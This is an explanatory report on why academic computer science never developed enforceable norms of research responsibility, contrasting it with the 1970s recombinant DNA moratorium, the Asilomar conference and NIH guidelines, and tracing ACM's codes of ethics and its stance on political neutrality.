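# Why computer science never built strong norms of research responsibility

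## What research norms are and how a field enforces them

Academic computer science, meaning university computing research and the conferences, journals, funders and professional societies around it, has few rules that can stop or change a project because of how its results might affect other people. Biology has more. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms). The colleagues complied, and binding rules followed. Computer scientists have resigned from projects, signed pledges and written codes of ethics, but little of this led to rules that researchers had to obey. Some parts of computing, above all security research, did develop norms that work, so the contrast with biology is not absolute. The political theorist Rob Reich and the computer scientist Moshe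 Vardi have each tried to explain why the two fields differ. The question has become more pressing with AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to loss of human control or human extinction.

### Three kinds of responsibility

A norm of research responsibility is a shared expectation that researchers will consider how their work may harm others and act accordingly, enforced by penalties such as the loss of a grant, a publication, a job or the respect of peers. Without such penalties, scientists' views about what their colleagues ought to do are opinions rather than norms in this sense.

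"Research ethics" covers several duties that have different enforcers. One is honesty. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) defines research misconduct as fabrication (making up data), falsification (manipulating materials or results so that the record is inaccurate) and plagiarism. ORI's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) confirms that the government kept to those three offences when it revised its misconduct regulation in 2024. Under this definition, a scientist who publishes a working method for hurting people has not committed misconduct if the data are accurate and earlier authors are credited.

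Researchers also have a duty to protect the people they study. Ethics review boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, enforce this duty by examining consent and risk before a study starts.

This report is about another kind of responsibility, for what other people can do with research results once they have them. It comes up most sharply in dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, argued in *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) that researchers must act to minimize misuse of their results. This is hard to enforce because the people at risk are not in the study, the harm may come years later, and somebody else usually causes it.

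In *The moral terrain of science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2014) distinguishes the minimum a duty requires from its ideal, and the duties of individuals from those of the community. Both distinctions matter for the misuse of research. Nearly every researcher in a field may sincerely hold an ideal that no one enforces as a minimum. A researcher who gives up a risky project alone makes the whole sacrifice, which may achieve nothing if another group finishes the work. Politi (2024), in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, argues that individual scientists may have no guidance on how to rank their duty to produce knowledge against their duties to society, and that a research community can reconcile these duties even when its members cannot do so individually.

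### Points of enforcement

A field enforces a norm by refusing something that a researcher needs. It can do so at six points.

| Point | Who can refuse | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Government agencies, foundations, companies | Money for the project |
| Ethics review | A review board, usually at the researcher's institution | Permission to begin or continue a study of human subjects |
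| The laboratory | The head of the group, the university or other employer | Staff, equipment, data and a place to work |
| Publication | Reviewers, editors and conference chairs | A place for the paper in a journal or conference |
| Society membership | A professional society | Membership, offices and honors |
| Licensing | A government or its licensing board | The legal right to practice |

These powers differ considerably in strength. A physician who loses a license cannot practice medicine, but a computer scientist needs no license to do research and can usually keep working after leaving a professional society. The National Academies identify research sponsors and scholarly publishers as the two key actors who vet computing research.

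Sponsors can enforce norms before they fund a project. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the ethics procedure that a former European Union research program, Horizon 2020, applied to every proposal in line for funding. Applicants filled in a checklist of the ethical issues they saw in their own work. Two or more outside experts then screened many of the proposals, and serious or complex cases could get a fuller assessment.

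Publishers act late, after researchers have chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) measured how much influence a conference still has by then, using submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that makes public even the papers it rejects. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 submissions for ethics review, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team traced 446 of these to a later public version. In 217, the authors had changed nothing that bore on the concern, and in another 153 they had changed mainly the wording. Only 76, or 17%, showed a change in methods or procedures, such as removing identifiers or adding a consent process. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their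 scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

The 17% only partly measures what ethics flags achieve. The sample leaves out papers that ICLR accepted and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and some flags were surely mistaken. Still, the figure shows how easily a project can continue after a conference rejects the paper.

The way computing research works makes that easier still. Conference proceedings count for at least as much as journals in many areas, the National Academies observe, and researchers also post papers in repositories without peer review and release code on sites such as GitHub. No single society covers the field. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the engineers' society IEEE and the Association for Computational Linguistics each have their own code or guidelines, and the large machine-learning conferences run their own ethics reviews.

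Research money came first from the American military. *Computing, research, and war*, an article in the ACM's magazine, traces most support for US AI research since the late 1950s and early 1960s to the military research establishment. In 1983 the $600-million Strategic Computing Program tied that research to three products: an autonomous land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle management system. Industrial money followed, and large companies came to have computing and data resources that few universities could match. Sponsors who want the weapon or the product are unlikely to object to what the research makes possible.

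### Human-subjects review in the United States

Ethics review is where an American university researcher is most likely to face a committee that can forbid a study. The federal regulation *Protection of Human Subjects* (45 CFR 46), the core of which researchers call the Common Rule, governs this review. It applies to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it, so it leaves out much of industry.

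A board has at least five members. At least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. It can send an observer, and it can suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not allow a study to proceed without the board's approval.

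All this power depends on the presence of a human subject. The rule defines one as "a living individual about whom an investigator" does either of two things in the course of research:

- obtains information or biological specimens through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyzes them; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates private information or specimens that identify the person.

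Private information covers behavior in a setting where people can reasonably expect that no one is observing or recording them. It also covers information they gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record.

Most computing research falls outside this definition. *ESR* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports that boards such as Stanford's treat work as not involving human subjects if its topic is an algorithm and not human behavior. A faster training method or a better way to search a database has no human subject, no matter how people later use it.

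Harder cases arise when people supply the data. Machine-learning researchers often hire crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labeling pictures or sentences. In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) point out that the labels come from the workers but are usually about something else, so the workers may not count as subjects. They cite a survey of 703 papers that used crowdworkers, published at the top language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020. Only 14 mentioned board review or an exemption from it, though some of the others may have had a review and not reported it. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in the same field, describes board review as typical for projects with human annotators, and review of wider effects on society as rare. Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. If one team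 collects data about workers and releases an anonymized version, and another team analyzes it, neither study needs review under some universities' policies, although a single study doing both would.

Within computing, researchers in human–computer interaction commonly go to a review board before they collect data from people. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, wrote that such review was becoming more common in computer science as AI research overlapped with psychology, neuroscience and sociology.

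Wider coverage would still do little about misuse, because of how the approval criteria limit the risks a board may consider. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board must find the risks to subjects reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that the study may yield. In counting the risks, however, it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The board therefore counts the value of the knowledge in a study's favor but ignores harm from applying it. In reviewing a study of how memory forms associations, for example, it would check whether the volunteers consented and whether the tasks could distress them, but not whether advertisers could use the findings to manipulate customers.

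Under the clause, the committee best able to stop a study is instructed to disregard the kind of harm at issue here. There is a reasonable case for this, since people chosen to judge consent forms and risks to volunteers have no special skill at forecasting, and a power to veto research for its political implications would be easy to abuse. Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, argues more broadly that institutions based much of their research oversight on an understanding of scientists' duties to society that is now out of date. Some universities have since tried separate reviews that do weigh effects on society.

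### One project, followed through

Suppose a group at an American university downloads several million photographs from public web pages and trains a model to identify strangers from a snapshot. The group wants to help find missing persons, but a stalker or a secret police force would find the model just as useful.

At the first stage, funding, a federal agency would require proof of board approval only if the work counted as human-subjects research and no exemption applied. The agency's reviewers might mark the proposal down for its likely uses, but in 2022 the National Academies were still recommending that sponsors require proposals to address the effects of such uses. The group may not need a grant, since the photographs are free and a company might donate the computing time.

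The review board would have to decide whether the people in the photographs are human subjects. The researchers never interact with them, and a picture on an open web page is not obviously private information, though a careful board might object that some people never knew anyone had posted theirs. Even then, the project would probably qualify for the exemption in 46.104(d)(4)(i) for secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available. Boards generally do not cover material from personal blogs or social media, according to *Ethics of Open Data* (2022). But Bernstein and colleagues note that researchers may regard public data as free to use while the people who posted it disagree. If a board did take the case, it could ask about consent and secure storage, but the stalker would be outside its remit.

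In a laboratory, the professor in charge can drop a project, a student can decline to work on it, and the university can withhold its computers. Each would be acting on personal judgment or local policy, because no general rule requires anyone to ask whether the project should go ahead.

The group then writes a paper. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about review board approval. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) answered "NA", which under the conference's guidelines means that the work involved neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects. The photograph group could give the same answer in good faith. A reviewer might still flag the paper, and the chairs might reject it. The group could then submit it to another conference, where the new reviewers may never learn of the flag, or immediately post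 the paper and the model online.

A professional society could expel the authors if they were members, but they have no license to lose and would keep their jobs and their model.

### What counts as a strong norm

Nobody in that example broke a rule. A more scrupulous group might well have dropped the project, but a strong norm has to constrain less scrupulous groups too. In each case, a norm of research responsibility therefore counts as strong if a researcher who disagrees with it would still have to change or stop the project.

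A norm must satisfy four conditions to meet the standard. It must cover harm to people outside the study. An identifiable person or body must be able to refuse the researcher something that is hard to get elsewhere. The refusal must come while the work can still change, or carry a penalty heavy enough that researchers plan around it. There should also be evidence that the norm has changed or stopped projects, since a rule can go unused for decades. A pledge that binds only its signers doesn't meet the standard. Neither does a resignation that leaves the project running with other staff, or a required paragraph about risks that changes only the paper.

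State backing helps, but the test doesn't require it, because peers who control something scarce can enforce a norm themselves. A strong norm can also be unwise and block valuable research. Human-subjects review is a useful comparison. It would easily pass the test for harm to participants, and many computer scientists already work under it, but for harm from the use of results it fails the first condition under the terms of the regulation itself.

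## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Molecular biologists built a norm close to that standard in the 1970s to guard against a hazard nobody had observed. No law or funder required the 1974 halt, but within two years researchers with federal grants were working under detailed safety rules and could lose their funding for breaking them.

### Splicing DNA

The experiments moved genes from one organism into another. A researcher took a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome, and opened it with a restriction enzyme, a bacterial protein that cuts DNA at particular points. The researcher then cut DNA from a second organism in the same way and mixed the two. Because the cut ends stick to each other, some rings closed with a foreign fragment inside. When such a ring was put back into a bacterium, the two multiplied together and formed a clone, a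 population of identical cells that all carried the new DNA.

This gave biologists a cheap way to make large amounts of a single gene and study it. The worry was about the bacterium they used, *Escherichia coli*. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) pointed out that strains of *E. coli* live in the human intestine and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A laboratory worker might swallow a few altered cells, which could pass their new DNA to bacteria in the gut. If that DNA included a gene for antibiotic resistance, a gene for a toxin or part of a tumor virus, it might then spread from person to person.

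Berg and his co-signers wrote of "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, knew of no case in which the technique had produced a hazardous organism, according to its draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976).

However, laboratory habits gave some grounds for concern. Many molecular biologists had come from chemistry or physics and had little training in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. These details come from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a careful history, though Donald Fredrickson was an interested party as the NIH director who issued the eventual rules.

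### From a telephone call to a moratorium

The historian of science Yi (2025) traces the earliest concerns about hazards to a proposal by Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford. Mertz planned to put spliced DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into bacteria. She described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and, that autumn, postponed the part of the work that involved bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg could not say with certainty that the laboratory's own staff were safe.

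Others were harder to persuade. The same summer, Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share samples of a hybrid virus unless the recipients acknowledged the possible hazard and agreed to precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, threatened to force him to share them. Fredrickson recounts that Lewis sent the samples a month later but also pressed NIH to make such an agreement a condition of sharing. NIH eventually did, making policy of a precaution that a junior scientist had been unable to enforce alone against a famous one.

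In January 1973, Berg held a meeting on tumor viruses at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast. The participants found no evidence that any known virus caused human cancer. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. Splicing did not come up in the proceedings.

That June, at a small research meeting called the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two researchers in the audience asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee, and to publish the request. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a few colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute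 of Technology (MIT) in April 1974.

Their letter appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974, with eleven signatures. It called for a moratorium, an agreed and temporary halt, on two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin production they did not already have; and
- linking DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

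The signers also asked colleagues to think hard before splicing other animal DNA into bacteria. They asked NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting early the next year.

The letter carried no penalty, but the National Library of Medicine reports that researchers everywhere observed the halt, though many protested. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, circulated a 16-page reply pledging to stop experiments already under way. It probably helped that the signers included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done the pioneering work on antibiotic resistance and were giving up their own lead. The moratorium also covered only two types of experiment and lasted only about seven months, and everyone knew that a meeting would soon reconsider it.

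### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting opened at Asilomar on February 24, 1975. NIH counted 150 attendees, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Berg had drawn up the final invitation list. In the opening talk, the biologist David Baltimore told participants that if they could not reach a consensus, they had no one else to turn to.

Agreement was hard because the rules would restrict some researchers more than others. Virologists and plasmid researchers each feared restrictions written by the other group. Berg later recalled that scientists acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own, according to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*. The working group on viruses at first proposed to go ahead under the existing precautions for tumor viruses. Lewis alone dissented, wanting to wait until safer carriers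 for the spliced DNA existed. Watson, who had signed the letter, now demanded an end to the moratorium, and Singer asked what had changed in six months.

Physical containment keeps organisms in a laboratory with air filters and sealed cabinets. The British molecular biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on biological containment, a further barrier that relies on bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could resume most experiments with these weakened organisms without waiting for proof that ordinary ones were harmless. One group of participants stayed up that night designing a safer virus. A day later the virus panel endorsed both kinds of containment.

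On the last morning the organizers presented a statement they had written overnight. The main principle of the published version (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, starting strict and loosening as knowledge grew. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* classified experiments as minimal, low, moderate or high risk. It also listed a few as too dangerous for any existing facility, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs or DNA that contained toxin genes.

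Four or five people voted against the provisional statement, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The next day the new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, so even scientists who had voted against it had to follow it to do this work with federal money.

### The NIH guidelines

The advisory committee then spent more than a year on permanent rules. It circulated a draft in the summer of 1975, and most of the critical letters called the draft too lax. A new subcommittee rewrote it, and in December the full committee voted item by item among three versions. Fredrickson held a public meeting in February 1976, with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and released the guidelines on June 23. The committee's members were nearly all scientists. They included Waclaw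 Szybalski, who had voted against the Asilomar statement, and Curtiss.

Singer (1977) explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that every permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed both a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological containment level, from EK1 to EK3. The K refers to K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human bowel.

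| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
| P3 | A laboratory kept below outside air pressure, with safety cabinets |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The ordinary K-12 strain |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
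| EK3 | An EK2 system whose safety tests in animals have confirmed |

The required combination depended on the source of the foreign DNA. DNA from harmless bacteria that already trade genes with *E. coli* needed only P1 and EK1, since the same mixture had presumably already occurred in nature. DNA from most plants needed P2 and EK1. Monkey or human DNA needed P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2, because a virus hidden in primate tissue would be the most likely to infect people.

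Some experiments were banned outright. Researchers could not clone DNA from agents such as the Lassa virus, clone the genes for botulinum toxin, or release altered organisms into the environment. They also could not give a microbe a drug resistance it was not known to acquire naturally, if that might undermine treatment. If DNA was known to make a harmful product, they could not grow more than ten liters of culture containing it unless the advisory committee granted an exception.

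### A chicken gene in 1977

A university biologist who wants to isolate the chicken gene for an egg-white protein might run a "shotgun" experiment. This means breaking up all the DNA in a chicken cell, splicing the fragments into plasmids, putting the plasmids into bacteria and searching the resulting colonies for the gene. Most of the fragments will be unknown, and some could include a dormant virus. For shotgun experiments with bird DNA, the guidelines required P3 physical containment and EK2 biological containment.

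A biologist applying to NIH for a grant had to include an estimate of the hazard and the planned containment. The university had to have a biohazard committee, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committees, which could inspect the laboratory and certify that its cabinets and air pressure met the P3 standard. The NIH study section, the panel of scientists that judged the application's merit, also checked the biologist's risk estimate. If the panel and the biologist could not agree, the question went to the national advisory committee or to the NIH office for recombinant DNA.

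For this work, the biologist must replace ordinary K-12 bacteria with an EK2 system that the NIH director has certified on the committee's advice. In January 1977 there were only three such systems. Two used the same crippled strain with different plasmids, and the third used a modified virus. The biologist must also train the staff, plan for accidents, and report any accident or serious illness.

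Once the biologist has the right clone, and tests show that it carries no harmful genes, the work can move down to P2 and EK1. If the biologist purifies the chicken DNA to 99% before splicing it and shows that it is harmless, either the physical or the biological containment level is one step lower from the start. This gave researchers a practical reason to reduce the hazard themselves, because purer DNA made the work cheaper and faster.

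If the project had used monkey DNA, it might have ended at the application stage, because no one had yet submitted an EK3 system for certification and few P4 laboratories existed.

NIH could enforce the guidelines through funding, because it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its support. At first the guidelines bound only NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but other federal agencies agreed to require the same of their own grantees. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense had done so by January 1977. The guidelines did not cover privately funded work, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their own powers to make the few private laboratories comply.

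### Why the rules relaxed

The strictest rules lasted about two and a half years. A revision that took effect in January 1979 relaxed containment requirements for *E. coli* experiments, after none had caused harm, and gave universities and other research institutions more responsibility for enforcement.

A clean record is weak evidence by itself, because good containment would produce one even if the hazard were real. The case for easing the rules also rested on what biologists knew about K-12. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, experts concluded that there was no serious possibility of accidentally turning the strain into a dangerous intestinal germ. NIH had argued more generally in 1976 that foreign genes would usually burden a bacterium. It calculated that a strain making up 90% of a population but growing 10% more slowly than its natural rival would shrink to one cell in a million in a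 little over a week.

Some of this evidence was available at Asilomar. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson and a colleague presented experiments there suggesting that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson concedes that the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb such evidence. The biologists may have been overcautious, but they had provided a way to correct the rules, which NIH was to review at least once a year. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a statute partly because an agency can revise guidelines faster than Congress can amend a law.

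### What the organizers left out

Asilomar is often cited as an example of scientists governing themselves, and AI researchers who met at the same conference center in 2017 named a set of principles after it. The 1975 agenda, which covered laboratory accidents, was much narrower than that reputation suggests. The organizers excluded biological weapons, which the recent international convention against them seemed to have dealt with, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Later disputes over dangerous pathogens would center on this kind of deliberate misuse.

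The participants also set aside wider ethical questions. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a group critical of genetic engineering, wrote that the meeting left out human genetic intervention and concentrated "on the means, not the ends". Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who attended, complained in 1975 that the participants had given no explicit consideration to the broader social or ethical implications of the research (reprinted in Inf'OGM, 2025).

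The organizers could defend the narrow agenda on practical grounds, since they had four days and could barely agree on accidents. But it also suited people who wanted to keep control of their field. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers present, recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the lawyers warned the scientists that others would step in if they did not act carefully. Another lawyer described lawsuits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to finish their work the next morning. Fear of legislation and concern for safety both gave them reason to act carefully, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome which mattered more.

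Some biologists objected to the process itself. In an open letter written partly by molecular biologists, the activist group Science for the People argued that the profession could not regulate the technique wisely alone, and called for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff later attacked the NIH arrangement as a conflict of interest, because the agency that paid for most of the research would also police it.

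### The Cambridge inquiry

The public entered the debate anyway. On the evening of the day NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, opened a special hearing on recombinant DNA. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said.

The city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, where scientists, physicians and other residents worked out local rules. If they failed to agree on rules the city council would accept, the city might ban the research. The board met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976. Harvard and MIT researchers explained their experiments to nonspecialists, and on other evenings the board staged debates between rival safety proposals. In February 1977 the council unanimously passed an ordinance that went beyond the NIH guidelines by creating a five-person city biohazards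 committee and requiring regular laboratory inspections. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other cities held their own inquiries.

In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser use Asilomar to argue against the heroic version of events. They argue that the biologists' self-policing was a small part of a much larger process, and that responsible rules emerged only after scientists had negotiated with people outside their profession. They compare it with the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt in 1939 to stop colleagues publishing on nuclear fission. Some physicists refused, and Szilard had no way to force them. When Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, they took the silence as confirmation that fission had military uses. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more generally that voluntary moratoria have rarely if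 ever been sufficient, especially once a powerful technology leaves the laboratory.

Aidinoff and Kaiser also credit the ordinance with building the trust that let Cambridge become a center of the biotechnology industry. That is harder to establish, because a city with Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted biotechnology companies under many sets of rules. It is also hard to show that the extra inspections made anyone safer, since the feared hazard never appeared. The inquiry's clearest achievement was to give residents a real say over a risk they would have shared.

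Defenders of Asilomar reply that scientists mostly regulated themselves. Congress considered at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 and passed none, so the national rules remained the guidelines that had grown out of the conference. The National Library of Medicine also describes the result as self-regulation, and says the scientists' early caution calmed public fears but caused a brief delay. Berg maintained in 2008 that the guidelines had been remarkably effective. He also thought that letting journalists into the meeting had encouraged responsible public discussion, although many scientists had feared it would hold the field back.

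Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as self-governance, meaning rules that a research community makes and enforces on its own members, with or without state backing. Scientists wrote the rules and staffed the panels that applied them, but a federal agency provided the penalty for breaking them. Peer pressure sustained the moratorium for seven months in a small field. By the time it ended, one of its signers wanted to abandon it, and nobody tested whether it would have lasted for years without NIH money behind it. When the government added lay members to the advisory committee, Fredrickson at first doubted that they could follow the science, but he later credited them with easing the political tension.

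### The fiftieth anniversary

About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology".

The 2025 meeting covered much of what the organizers had left out in 1975, including biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms and the use of AI in biology. It also brought in many younger researchers and people from other fields.

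Participants spent three months drafting and endorsing short texts that they called entreaties, and published 27 of them in place of a joint statement. Each needed the support of at least 10% of those attending, or roughly 30 people, so publication doesn't mean that the participants as a whole agreed. One entreaty condemned biological weapons. Another offered a way to assess the risks of releasing engineered organisms. A third proposed graded access to the data behind AI models for biology, modeled on the biosafety levels that grew out of the first conference. In 1975 NIH turned the conference statement into interim rules within a day, whereas the entreaties are recommendations with no penalty for ignoring them.

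Before the new Asilomar conference had finished, civil society groups and academics challenged the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals it might produce, in an open statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, thought it had been right to leave the matter to experts in 1975, when very few people could do the work. The tools have since become cheap and widely available, and he now doubts that a meeting like the first could happen again. Participants discussed the recent example of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences. Its developers had left the viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but within a month of its publication, a user had added them back and posted the altered model on GitHub.

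## The ACM codes of ethics and the dispute over licensing

NIH could withhold grants from biologists who broke its rules. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947 and now the largest computing society, had no such power over computer scientists, because they did not depend on it for research money. It relied mainly on a professional code, a written statement of what it expected from its members. Some members also asked ACM to oppose particular uses of computing, above all in war, and later to support a legal license for software engineers. ACM declined both requests.

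### The first codes

ACM's Council, its governing body, adopted its first Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing on November 11, 1966. ACM lists three successors, from 1972, 1992 and 2018. The 2018 code was still current in November 2025.

*Codes of Ethics*, a textbook appendix, summarizes the five main principles, or canons, of the 1972 code. Members had to act with integrity, raise the competence and prestige of the profession, accept responsibility for their own work, act with professional responsibility, and use their special knowledge to advance human welfare. Several detailed provisions required members to represent employers and clients faithfully, accept only work they were qualified to do, and design systems that met the client's operational needs.

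Under the fifth and last canon, members were to consider the public's health, privacy and general welfare. Its only practical instructions were about personal data, such as collecting as little as possible and limiting who could see it. A programmer assigned to a bombing system would have found plenty of guidance in the code on working competently, but only one general line relevant to whether to accept the assignment.

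### Vietnam and political neutrality

In 1968 New York programmers formed Computer Professionals for Peace to oppose military work. They replaced "Professionals" with "People" in October 1970 because members felt the old name "smacked of elitism", according to a blog post about the group's newsletter, *Computer People for Peace*. According to Collective Action in Tech, an archive of protests by technology workers, the group pressed ACM to adopt an anti-war position, and its New York members collected 320 signatures on petitions against the military's use of technology.

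Joan Greenbaum, one of the founders, recalls the group's protest at a huge computer conference in Atlantic City in May 1970. Members handed out leaflets about Honeywell, a computer maker that earned 34% of its sales from war work, and carried black balloons printed with "Honeywell Kills" until the police escorted them from the main floor. By September, pressure from computer workers had led ACM to include panels on the social implications of their work at its own annual conference. A group from Stanford joined the protesters there in calling for a pledge not to work for firms with military contracts.

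ACM was willing to help in an individual case. At an ACM conference, the group raised $470 toward bail for Clark Squire, a programmer on trial in New York with other Black Panthers, and got ACM to promise to investigate. A jury later acquitted all the defendants.

The group had at most 200 members and little presence in universities. Greenbaum explains that computer science was just emerging from mathematics departments, and that very few students saw themselves as computer scientists. She recalls that FBI surveillance and blacklisting kept some members out of work for several years. The group dissolved in 1974 and offered its mailing list to Science for the People, which challenged the biologists at Asilomar in an open letter the next year.

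Meanwhile ACM kept its distance from political questions. In January 1974 a correspondent at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1974) was pleased to hear that the society did not plan to take official positions on a number of social issues, according to a letter in the files of the laboratory's director, John McCarthy. The matter was still under discussion in May 1975, when ACM's president devoted a letter in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, to guidelines for "deeply political/social issues". Under ACM's *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery*, members can now petition on "questions of importance", including the society's public position, and such a question can go to a vote of the membership.

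ACM had a reasonable case for neutrality, since its members disagreed about the war and their expertise in computing gave them no special authority on foreign policy. Physicists reached a similar conclusion. In 1967 Charles Schwartz, a nuclear physicist and antiwar activist, proposed an amendment that would have let 1% of the American Physical Society's members call a vote on any social or scientific issue. The members voted it down because they thought the society should not take public stands on social issues, according to the society's *To Advance and Diffuse the Knowledge of Physics*. Political reticence therefore did not distinguish computing from physics, an older science with far more experience of weapons.

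ACM also made exceptions to its neutrality. In letters to its magazine, Gottlieb, Capuano and colleagues (1978) discuss a Council resolution that ACM would neither cooperate with nor co-sponsor meetings in the Soviet Union. The resolution was easier to defend than a statement on what members should build, because it governed the society's own activities. But it was plainly political, so the Council could act politically when enough of its members agreed.

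### The 1984 statement on reliability

By the early 1980s the public had a different worry, that banks, hospitals and government offices now depended on machines that might break down. In 1981 the US Office of Technology Assessment and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published studies of how vulnerable societies had become to computer failures. Computer scientists responded in 1984 with a public statement meant to strengthen confidence in computer systems and commit the profession to the welfare of the people its systems affected (Kennedy, *The Boundaries of Responsibility*, 2025).

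Since the Vietnam War, some engineers and computer scientists had wanted ACM to speak out against military uses of computing and against research paid for by the Defense Department. Kennedy finds that the 1984 statement rejected those calls in favor of a narrower view of harm and professional responsibility.

The narrower view had practical advantages. Computer scientists were experts on why systems fail, and hawks and pacifists could agree that systems should work. However, a duty of reliability only requires making a system do what its owner intends, so a surveillance network that never crashed would satisfy it.

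The argument resumed during the debate over President Reagan's missile defense program, when some computer scientists formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility outside ACM. An article in Communications of the ACM from that period reported that many people in computing wanted ACM to go beyond sharing information and take a more active part in government and legislation.

### How the clause on harm changed

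The next code, ACM (1992), made "Avoid harm to others" a principle of its own. The principle "prohibits use of computing technology in ways that result in harm" to users, the general public, employees or employers. The examples were mostly of loss and damage, such as destroyed files and time spent removing computer viruses. But ACM also told members that they would often need to assess a system's social consequences and might have to "blow the whistle" if their superiors ignored a serious danger.

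ACM (2018) shortened the heading to "Avoid harm", defined harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust", and dropped the flat prohibition. Where harm is an intentional part of a system, the people responsible must now "ensure that the harm is ethically justified", and they must minimize harm in every case.

| Code | How the duties begin | Duty concerning harm |
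|---|---|---|
| 1972 | "An ACM member shall" | Consider the public's health, privacy and general welfare |
| 1992 | "As an ACM member I will" | Do not use computing in ways that harm users, the public, employees or employers |
| 2018 | "A computing professional should" | Avoid and minimize harm; make sure that any intended harm is justified |

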